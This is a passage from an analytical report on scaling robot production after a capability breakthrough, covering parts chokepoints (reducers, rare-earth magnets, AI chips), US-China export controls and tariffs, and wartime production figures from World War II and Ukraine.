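Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The increase for synthetic rubber was much larger, but production started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build even with the government paying.

The drone figures look wrong. Denain and Rivière write that production of these drones went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. Growth of 32 percent a year could hardly have achieved that in so short a time. The factor of 1.32 is close to the 1.29 a year implied by their trend for all drones, so the row may describe the whole drone market. Correcting it wouldn't lower their estimate, since it falls outside their range anyway. The real figures for Ukraine would probably be evidence that production of simple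 machines can grow faster.

Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying each type's current annual growth factor by it. Output of wheeled robots, for example, now grows by a factor of 1.22 a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives 1.71, which cuts the doubling time from 42 months to about 16. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established types and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds. Output of robotic arms would take about 20 months to double at the low end of the range, because it now grows so slowly.

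This is a rough method, and the answer depends on the date chosen for the start of the shock. American tank output was already more than doubling every year before the date used here. Denain and Rivière don't know whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. A wartime government could order carmakers to build tanks, and no robot company has that power. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than tanks did.

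### Factories and parts

The other method is to ask what would hold robot makers back if they had all the money and customers they wanted.

Robot makers would need new factories. Building one in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, but Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 is realistic if money is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more. If output were doubling every seven or eight months, a country that started 15 months after its rival would be two doublings behind, with about a quarter of the rival's output.

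Western countries could avoid most of that wait by converting car plants. Ford changed a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière expect a full conversion in the United States to take 6 to 10 months. Switching from cars to robots is a bigger change than switching to a new kind of car, though, and the plants' owners would have to agree.

The study bases its estimate of the factory space needed to make robots on RoboFab, a humanoid plant run by the American company Agility. The plant covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's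 in Texas. Building those factories would take 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

The staffing figure may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same staffing per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot. But RoboFab now makes at most 500 robots a year, a twentieth of its target, so even its planned output is unproven.

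Parts are the other limit. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings, so robot makers are unlikely to run out of either. Precision reducers are much scarcer. These are the gearboxes at a robot's joints, which trade a motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in load-bearing joints such as hips, and a typical humanoid needs six:

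3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, give the same limit of 500,000 robots a year, because 2 million are made annually and each robot needs four. The true limit today is lower because other machines also need reducers. Making 750,000 quadruped robots a year could alone use up the world's output of planetary reducers.

More complex hands would lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, a humanoid might need three times as many reducers. The hands are also scarce. The Chinese start-up LinkerBot, which supplies more than 80 percent of the advanced robot hands in use, plans to double its capacity to 10,000 a month, enough for 60,000 two-handed robots a year, according to iDNES.cz, a Czech news site that draws on Bloomberg. Robots that assemble missiles would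 probably need more than the simple grippers that are enough for moving boxes.

These constraints are temporary. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times looser than those of computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and they think a demand shock could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

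Estimates that ignore the supply of parts can be far higher. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that manufacturers could make a billion humanoids a year within five years, mainly by converting car plants. He measures the plants' capacity by the weight of material they handle. A car weighs perhaps 20 times as much as a humanoid, so the plants that make the world's roughly 90 million vehicles a year could make well over a billion robots. Epoch's figures on floor space imply that they could make only about 90 million. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present output.

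Todd's price forecast is easier to believe. He assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000.

### A surge that begins at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine the two methods in a scenario where robots become good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. If growth then sped up as it did in past emergencies, humanoid output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their final figures for humanoids are lower because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

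| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can grow soonest because makers don't need purpose-built factories to increase output. Even the plausible case for humanoids, ten million a year, would require a larger supply of parts other than reducers. It would take about eight times the torque sensors and precision encoders that Epoch can find in today's output, though public data on these parts probably understate that output.

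Forecasts that don't assume a sudden leap in ability are much lower. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 humanoids in 2030. Bank of America expects 10 million a year, but not until 2035, according to iDNES.cz.

If humanoid output rose smoothly from 200,000 to 3 million a year, the world would have built about 3 million more humanoids by the end of 2030, or fewer if most of the growth came late. For comparison, the United States has roughly 13 million factory workers. China probably has around 100 million, though Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that also draws on Bloomberg, puts the number at tens of millions.

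How many workers robots could replace depends on how fast the robots work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an earlier review for Epoch, found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, but can work 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, a robot working 140 hours a week does 35 hours of a person's work, so 3 million robots would replace slightly under 3 million workers. At full human speed they would replace about 10 million, equal to most of the American factory workforce but only about a tenth of China's.

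So a given number of robots would help the United States more than China. But Chinese firms now build nearly all humanoid robots, and the US government would have to buy from China or build a domestic industry first.

### How this fits an economy that doubles every year

In Epoch's clearly achievable case, humanoid output doubles every 9 to 12 months after the shock, and in its plausible case, every 6 to 8 months. Both rates are at least as fast as the yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought expect from automated production, though Binder's figure is for the whole economy, which is much harder to double than one small industry.

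Three million humanoids at $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, or about 0.3 percent of annual US GDP. An industry of that size can grow by taking plants from carmakers, motors from drone makers and workers from almost anywhere. To double in size, a whole economy must also double its steelworks, mines and power stations, because it has nowhere else to take resources from.

The estimates also differ over who builds and staffs the factories. In Epoch's scenario, people do. Binder and Forethought assume that robots do, so their yearly doubling can begin only when there are enough robots for the work. Forethought notes that producing millions of humanoids would take years even after somebody had perfected one.

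The two accounts can therefore both be right, with Epoch's describing the first few years and Binder's the years after, but only if the first stage goes well. In Binder's model, which uses American data, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Epoch's plausible case would give the whole world between 4 and 8 million new humanoids after three years, and at the same rate of growth, only the top of that range would pass 20 million by the fourth year. Reaching 20 million would take longer in the clearly achievable case, unless robots were already helping to build robots. Even if the surge succeeded, a war in 2029 would come too early for robots to make up for a shortage of workers in a large economy.

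### How useful robots are now

Epoch's scenario depends on robots becoming much more capable than they are now. Alex Zhou, LinkerBot's founder, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand did real work. He sells robot hands, so he has a reason to say that robots need better ones, but other evidence supports his account. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Smart Analytics Global puts a much larger share in industrial and commercial use, but An ninh Thủ đô adds that few of those robots yet do economically valuable work.

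Rivière and Denain judged robots of any shape on five industrial tasks in February 2026. Robots were in regular commercial use for only one of them, picking and placing goods of different weights and fragility, which Amazon's Vulcan arm does at close to human speed. A humanoid made by the American firm Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed 95 percent accuracy, at about a quarter of human speed. No one had tried using a robot to connect the cables inside a computer case. In the best attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a robot positioned wooden planks while a person drove in all the screws.

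Robots' main weakness was transfer, the ability to handle objects and places they had not trained on. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, showed a robot opening a lock with a key, but did not show it opening a different lock. A factory that makes one product for years can train its robots for that product, but an arms plant that has to switch from one missile to another, or a builder on a new site, needs robots that can adapt.

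Reliability matters more as a job gets longer. If a robot does each step correctly 95 percent of the time, it finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 98 percent of the time. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots manage over 99 percent reliability, while Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52 percent on a set of difficult household tasks. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility has reached the reliability that industry needs in some specific jobs, but not in general-purpose work.

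Hands are the hardest part to get right. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none of these can withstand heavy use. He also warns that demonstration videos may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the money now going into training humanoid robots will not make them dexterous. His main reason is that companies train the robots largely on video of people at work, which doesn't record what those people's hands feel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks still expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they won't look like today's models or like people.

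Newer evidence is more favourable to robots. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, though not in sensitivity. Newman would answer that no hand yet combines dexterity with human strength, touch and durability. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's latest general model, Astra, which was not designed to control machines, learned on its own to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. If general models can direct robots this well, makers may need much less training data for each new task, and the weakness in transfer that Epoch found in February could shrink quickly.

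Factory use is also further along than Brooks's criticism suggests. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they are 99 percent reliable at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are notoriously hard for robots to handle. But at that rate, if a pack had 20 connectors, nearly one pack in five would still contain a mistake that someone had to find.

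Brooks may well be right about today's robot hands, but he could still be wrong about factories, because a plant can redesign parts so that a gripper can hold them and put sensors in the workbench instead of the fingers. The evidence so far suggests that robots can do a growing list of particular jobs. It doesn't yet support the sudden jump to most manual work that Epoch's scenario starts with. If robots improved more slowly than that, demand for them would also rise more slowly.

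### What would show which pace is right

The date of the surge matters more than most of the figures that depend on it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering questions from Epoch, expect robots on sale to be able to assemble IKEA furniture in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030. Only 32 people answered the first question and 23 the second. If these forecasts are right, a surge at the end of 2027 is about two years too early, and robot output would reach the level in Epoch's scenario around the end of 2032.

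Humanoid sales will be most informative in 2028. If output keeps doubling every six months, makers would produce about 64,000 humanoids in 2026, 256,000 in 2027 and a million in 2028. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 for 2026 is close to that trend. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that AgiBot, a Chinese firm, had built 20,000 in total by September. But a million humanoids would need twice today's supply of planetary reducers. If reducer output only doubles by 2028, as Epoch expects on present plans, humanoid production will almost certainly fall below the trend. A tenfold rise in orders for the machines that cut reducers would be an early sign of a real surge in production.

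Repeat orders would be better evidence than total sales that humanoids do useful work. A factory that buys ten for a trial, encouraged by a government agency, may never want another. If it then orders a thousand at full price, the robots are probably useful. China's economic planning agency has already warned that too many firms are following a craze for humanoids. Antena 3 reports that Unitree's shares lost about half their value after soaring on their first day of trading.

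Robot output per employee would show whether Binder's faster stage had begun. RoboFab's plans amount to 20 robots a year per employee. If robot plants and their suppliers doubled their output several times without hiring, robots would be taking over the work of making robots. An industrial explosion would also require the rest of industry to grow quickly. A country that made millions of humanoids while its supply of electricity and machine tools grew by a few percent a year would only have a large new robot industry.

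## Who controls the parts and machines, and whether they can be withheld

Estimates of how many robots the world could make assume that every maker can buy whatever parts exist. In a serious industrial contest, the United States and China might each refuse to sell the other what it needs. A refusal does lasting damage only at a chokepoint, which is a part, material or machine with so few suppliers that withholding it can stop the buyer's production. The damage ends when the buyer finds another supplier, redesigns the product or builds its own plant.

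### The inputs to a robot

Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's current annual output of each main part could supply if all of it went to humanoids. The table lists some of their figures alongside the leading producers. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long a rich country that makes little of an input would need to replace a supplier that cut it off. The estimates are based on about two years for a new Western plant, and longer where the process is hard to learn.

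| Input | Humanoids a year from today's output | Leading producers | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | Japan, China | 2–4 years |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | Japan, China | 2–4 years |
| Torque sensors, precision encoders | 1.25 million | Germany, Japan, China | 2–3 years |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | Western Europe, China | 2–4 years |
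| Servo motors | 4.5 million | Japan, China, Germany | 1–2 years if magnets are available |
| Rare-earth magnets | not limiting | China, over 90% | 3 years for a plant, up to 10 for the whole supply chain |
| Batteries | about 1 billion | China, about three-quarters | little need, for robots |
| Advanced AI chips | not estimated | Taiwan, to American designs | 5 years or more |
| Machine tools | not estimated | China by volume, Japan and Germany for precision | 5 years or more for the most precise |

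Reducers are the scarcest of these parts but a poor chokepoint. Japanese firms such as Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated the market. Chinese reducer makers now accept lower profits and invest heavily, and Denain and Rivière think they improve their designs far faster because their suppliers and customers are close by. If China stopped selling reducers to American robot makers, they would turn to Japan, and Chinese robot makers would buy more at home if Japan cut them off. Either cutoff would raise prices and delay orders, but production would probably recover within a few years.

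Rare-earth magnets are cheap and plentiful, but nearly all of them come from China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in the American company MP Materials, which plans to open a second magnet plant in 2028 and raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. If a humanoid needs four kilograms of magnets, that would be enough for 2.5 million humanoids a year. But makers of cars, missiles and wind turbines will want the same magnets, and the plant will need refined rare earths, some of which hardly anyone outside China produces. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are weaker, so using them would make a robot's motors heavier.

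China also dominates battery production, but it couldn't stop other countries from building robots by withholding batteries. The world makes 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, a quarter of it outside China. If a humanoid carries two kilowatt-hours, that quarter would be enough for 250 million humanoids a year. A cutoff would hurt makers of electric cars and grid storage much more than robot makers.

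Makers of reducers and screws need very precise grinding machines, and both China and the United States buy many of their best machine tools from Japan and Germany. Governments have found such sales hard to police. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, despite a Western embargo.

### The price of doing without China

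Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one version of Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. A buyer could still afford the more expensive robot if it worked well. If a robot replaces $5,040 of labour a week, as Binder assumes, the more expensive one would earn back the cost of its parts in 26 weeks instead of nine.

Tripling the price of robots alone would also do little to slow an automated economy, because growth in Binder's model stays fast even when robots and computing cost ten times as much.

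The cost gap would matter more in the years before robots can do most jobs, when American makers have to win customers from Chinese ones. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production, as Todd assumes, makers without Chinese parts would need almost five doublings to get from $131,000 to $46,000, and Chinese makers' costs would be falling in the meantime. The estimate also covers only price. If plants outside China can't make enough of a part, robot makers won't be able to get enough of it, even at three times the price, until somebody builds more plants.

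### How China has used its control of minerals

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shipments fell sharply while companies waited for approval. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran out of magnets. Elon Musk said the controls had also affected Tesla's Optimus robot, because Chinese officials wanted assurance that the magnets would not go into weapons.

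Arms makers were less likely to get a licence. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that one supplier of drone parts to the American military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for other sources of magnets. These disruptions were fairly short, and by that August China had approved enough licences for total magnet exports to recover, so they are weak evidence of what a full ban lasting several years would do.

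According to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China widened its rare earth controls in October 2025 and added controls on battery technology and industrial diamonds. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The licences introduced in April 2025 are still required.

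Beijing has treated other minerals, namely gallium, germanium and antimony, in much the same way. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, which many saw as retaliation for American chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). But a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

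In late November 2026, an American carmaker could buy Chinese minerals with a licence, but an arms maker could not legally buy them for military use. This policy puts pressure on American weapons production without giving every American manufacturer a reason to find new suppliers. But it is difficult to enforce, because the same motor maker may supply both a car plant and a missile plant, and American officials don't know where many defence suppliers buy their parts.

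The truce could also end soon. The wider trade deal between the two countries expires on 10 January, and Voice of America reports that Washington announced plans in late November for a 20 percent tariff on China over its excess manufacturing capacity. A company deciding where to build a robot factory can't rely on a supply of magnets that China renews for two months at a time.

When a country exploits a chokepoint, it gives the countries it cuts off a reason to reduce their dependence. China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan got about 90 percent of its supply from China. Japan then paid for new mines abroad, built up stocks and found ways to use less. About a decade later, China's share of its supply had fallen to roughly 60 percent. That pace would be far too slow for a country whose rival was doubling its output every year or two.

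### American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It can do this because the supply chain is concentrated. American firms design the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

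China is trying to replace all of this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a printing machine, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for it to produce working chips. Even with a prototype, China is still a long way from having a large industry with good yields.

Like the mineral controls, the chip controls have become part of a wider bargain. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States still has a large lead in AI computing power, according to Guo and Xu's figures.

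The controls matter for robot production mainly because they could delay the AI that China needs to run its factories. They would have much less effect once China had a good enough model, whether it built or stole it. Washington could also block sales of the smaller chips that robots carry. Many Chinese humanoids use Nvidia's, but Chinese firms could replace these sooner than the data-centre chips because they don't need to be as powerful.

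The United States is also vulnerable. It fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, according to a presidential finding published in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. A war over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies to both sides at once.

Existing data centres and robots keep working after a seller cuts off chips or magnets, whereas an economy uses up fuel and has to replace it. Withholding chips or magnets therefore stops a rival from adding machines but leaves it with those it has, so it hurts most when the rival is trying to grow quickly.

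### The American listing of foreign-made robots

The United States has also restricted what it buys. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, keeps a register of security risks called the Covered List. On 28 July 2026 it put advanced robots made abroad on that list. New models of these devices can't get the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can sell them in the country.

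The FCC's official notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), lists all foreign-produced advanced robotic devices and identifies them by where they are made, regardless of who makes them. A robot made in Japan or Germany therefore needs an exemption just as one made in China does. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) describes the listing the same way, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026) describes it as a bar on new Chinese robots.

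The FCC listing covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, have sensors and a network connection, and work at a distance from their operator, such as humanoids, quadrupeds, warehouse vehicles and robot lawn mowers. The exclusions described in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) include connected cars, medical devices, fixed industrial robots, and drones, which have their own listing. The robotic arms that do most of the automated work in factories can therefore still be imported.

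Several other exemptions limit the effect:

- Companies can go on importing and selling models that the FCC approved before 28 July, and owners can keep using robots they have already bought.
- The federal government can still buy and use foreign robots, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026).
- The Department of War can exempt a robot or a whole class of robots if it finds no unacceptable risk and the maker has a plan to move production to the United States.

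The rule covers every foreign country, but in practice it mostly keeps out robots that depend on China. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the first two exemptions went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse and factory robots. A South Korean maker of factory vehicles and several American firms received theirs in October. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) warns that a company whose supply chain relies heavily on China is very unlikely to get an exemption, whatever it promises to build in America.

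The security concern behind the listing is reasonable. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes an incident in which someone gained remote access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. A hostile government that could do the same to robots in munitions plants might halt production without withholding parts.

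The listing does less to secure the supply of parts. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65 percent of its component costs, or 75 percent from 2029. But Morrison Foerster notes that the component test does not apply to off-the-shelf commercial products. An American company might be able to assemble such a robot in Texas from mostly Chinese parts and sell it freely. The United States would gain an assembly plant, but China could still stop production there by withholding the magnets.

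The investment promised so far is modest. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List, Reports Conditional Approvals Granted* (2026) reports that 71 companies had received exemptions by late November, across all the product types on the list, including drones and routers. Those companies had promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 American jobs (about 66 per company).

### The proclamation of October 2026 and the cost of protection

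A different measure covers fixed robots and machine tools. On 28 October 2026 Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026) under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. Section 232 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump accepted the Commerce Department's finding that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts pose such a threat.

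According to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), the president told the commerce secretary and the trade representative to negotiate with other countries and report back within 180 days, or by about 26 April 2027. He did not impose a tariff, but if the talks fail, the law requires him to take whatever other action he considers necessary, which could mean tariffs or quotas.

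The finding shows why Trump might hesitate to impose a tariff. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) lists the department's conclusions, including that the United States imports most types of robots and machinery and makes less than it uses. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) adds that the defence industry needs this equipment to increase production quickly. American plants made about $86 billion worth of it in 2024, while the industries that rely on it shipped $7.1 trillion of goods. A tariff would protect equipment makers at the expense of the much larger industries that use the equipment, including the makers of missiles and ships.

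American manufacturers made this objection during the investigation. In Window and Door's *National Association of Manufacturers Releases Statement on New Tariffs*, the association's president supports making more robots at home but warns that tariffs would raise the cost of factory equipment and could stall investment in new plants.

The one-good economy described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much replacing imported machines would slow growth. Suppose a country reinvests half its output and imports half its equipment. If it replaces those imports with domestic machines that cost 25 percent more, its output takes about 2.6 years to double instead of 2.3. After ten years, its output would be about a third lower than if it had kept importing.

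Protection could still make economic sense if domestic makers improved quickly. If costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production, one doubling would eliminate a 25 percent cost disadvantage, provided that foreign makers' costs stayed the same. Those costs would probably fall too, because foreign makers would also be producing more. The case for protection therefore rests mainly on security. A country might sensibly accept slower growth in peacetime if an embargo would otherwise stop its growth.

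The government's other measures try to limit reliance on foreign equipment while still letting American factories get the machines they need. It has put a 100 percent tariff on certain drones and critical drone parts (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Bolsters National Security and Strengthens U.S. Supply Chains*, 2026). But when it raised duties on metal products in April 2026, it temporarily charged fixed industrial machinery only 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for most similar goods (White House, *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*). The FCC also gave Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American chip plants.

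Subsidies would avoid part of the dilemma, because they make domestic machines cheaper without making foreign ones more expensive. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) says that the proclamation lists an investment incentive programme as a possible remedy, and that a Pentagon office already lends money to firms expanding production of robots and machinery. Taxpayers would bear the cost of the programme. To reduce dependence on China, it would have to pay for parts and machine tools as well as assembly plants.

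### Which chokepoints would survive a fast build-out

Fast growth makes even a temporary chokepoint much more damaging. If a country's output would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year, a three-year delay leaves it about a third smaller than it would have been. If output would otherwise double every year, the same delay leaves it seven-eighths smaller. Stockpiles also run out sooner. A two-year supply of magnets at today's rate of use lasts only about 15 months if use doubles every year.

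A shortage of reducers, screws, sensors or motors would probably not delay anyone for long. Several countries make these parts, and even reducer output could rise many times over if demand surged. A government that feared an embargo could also stockpile the parts fairly cheaply before a build-out began.

China's control of magnets should last longer, but it will weaken if American and allied plants open on time. The first magnets from those plants could go to robots and weapons, which need far fewer than the whole economy does. Developing the capacity to refine the rarer elements will take longer. AI could help by designing motors that use less of these elements, but someone would still have to build the refineries and learn to run them. China therefore has most to gain from withholding magnets in the next few years.

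Advanced chips and the most precise machine tools are likely to remain chokepoints the longest, because making them depends on skills that firms have built up over decades. An AI that mastered those skills could help a country make its own sooner, but a country cut off from chips would find it harder to develop that AI. The United States shares control of these chokepoints with other governments, since the chip factories are in Taiwan, the machines that print the chips come from the Netherlands, and the best machine tools come from Japan and Germany. To hold back China's build-out, it would need those governments to keep blocking sales to one of their largest customers, even while American tariffs and listings restricted their exports.

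## How far more hardware means more military strength

Suppose a state gets the chips, magnets and machine tools it needs and builds ten times as many weapons as before. It will be stronger, but probably not ten times stronger, because weapons have to reach the fighting, find targets and get past the enemy's defences.

The best evidence that the quantity of hardware matters comes from the Second World War. Mark Harrison's *Why the Rich Won* (2004) adds up what each side built while at war.

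| Weapons built | Allies | Axis | Allied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 25.3 million | 13.0 million | 1.9 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Guns | 1,357,000 | 462,000 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | over 4 to 1 |
| Major warships (for Germany, submarines only) | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 to 1 |

The Allies' advantage in soldiers was only about 1.4 to 1. Harrison concludes that they won through material superiority, not because their troops were braver or better led. British and American troops often lost when they met the Axis on equal terms, but only the Allies could replace their losses after a bad decision.

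The Allies' economic advantage took years to make a difference in World War II. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, dates the change to 1942. In 1941 the Allied great powers had twice the GDP of the Axis powers, yet Germany and Japan were winning through surprise, speed and skill. By 1944 the ratio was 3.3 to 1 and the Axis was collapsing. Harrison argues that differences in skill and morale tend to even out in a long war, so resources eventually decide the outcome.

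A large economy also has to produce the right weapons at the right time. The Soviet and German economies were about the same size before the Second World War, and the German invasion badly damaged the Soviet one. But Harrison (2000) finds that Soviet industry mobilised faster and produced more weapons at every stage. In the First World War, Germany and Austria-Hungary built more field guns than the Allies and still lost, partly because the Allies built far more aircraft and tanks.

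### Shells and drones in Ukraine

Dagens' *Russia not seeking peace* (2026) reports an estimate by Estonia's foreign intelligence service that Russia's shell production rose more than 17-fold in four years. The service estimates that Russian factories made 3.5 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and about 7 million in 2025. Over the four years, output doubled about once a year on average, which is as fast as Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow, though for only one kind of product.

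Yet Russian guns fire much less than they did at the start of the war. According to Focus.ua's *У РФ виробництво снарядів зросло у 17 разів*, which draws on the same Estonian report, they fired up to 60,000 rounds a day in spring 2022, but the rate later settled at 10,000 to 15,000. Russia began the war with about 20 million rounds and used most of them in two years. Production of seven million rounds a year is about 19,000 a day, less than a third of the peak rate of fire. Imports from North Korea may have met up to half of Russia's daily needs in late 2025, and Russia is probably putting some shells back into reserve.

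The 17-fold figure may be too high. Zayakin (2026), in *Explosive growth*, finds from freight records that Russia's output of explosives has only tripled since before the war. Both estimates can be right only if Russia has moved a lot of explosives from other uses into shells. There may also be a shortage of gun barrels. Smart (2026), in the newsletter article *Russia Stockpiles NEW HOWITZERS Near Finland as Frontline Guns Fail*, says a howitzer barrel lasts roughly 1,500 to 2,500 shots, so a gun firing 400 rounds a month would wear one out in four to six months.

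According to *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* (Axe, 2026), Ukraine now needs about a million shells a year, and it makes half of them and gets the rest from allies. Russia fires roughly four or five times as many, but its advances are down by two-thirds compared with 2024. Early in 2024, when Ukraine was desperately short of shells, it had to give up the town of Avdiivka. So a defender that is short of shells can lose ground, but once it has enough, the attacker may gain very little from having many more.

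One reason is that drones now do much of the killing. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching the drone's camera feed. Estimates of drone output vary widely. The figures below come from *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* and two TechRadar articles, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* and *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*.

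| Country | Origin of the figure | Drones a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | President Zelensky, July 2026 | 10 million |
| Ukraine | Yegor Firsov, soldier and former MP | 8–9 million in 2026, FPV only |
| Ukraine | National plan | over 7 million in 2026 |
| Ukraine | Independent analysts | 5–6 million in 2026 |
| Russia | Ukrainian defence ministry | over 7 million planned for 2026, FPV only |
| Russia | Ukrainian intelligence | 1.2–1.8 million |

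The two figures for Russia both come from Ukrainian officials and differ at least fourfold, so they probably count different things. The trend is clearer than the absolute numbers. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that drone deliveries to the Ukrainian defense ministry's procurement agency have grown almost 3.7-fold in a year, though this measures purchases rather than total production.

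Drones have changed how both armies fight. Firsov told UA.News that Russian assault groups once numbered in the dozens and now often consist of a few people, because Ukrainian commanders can watch every movement on a screen. Ukraine had only about 1.3 strike drones for each Russian one, so it slowed the Russians without a large advantage in drone numbers. Drones seem to help whichever side is defending.

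### When twice as many is four times as strong

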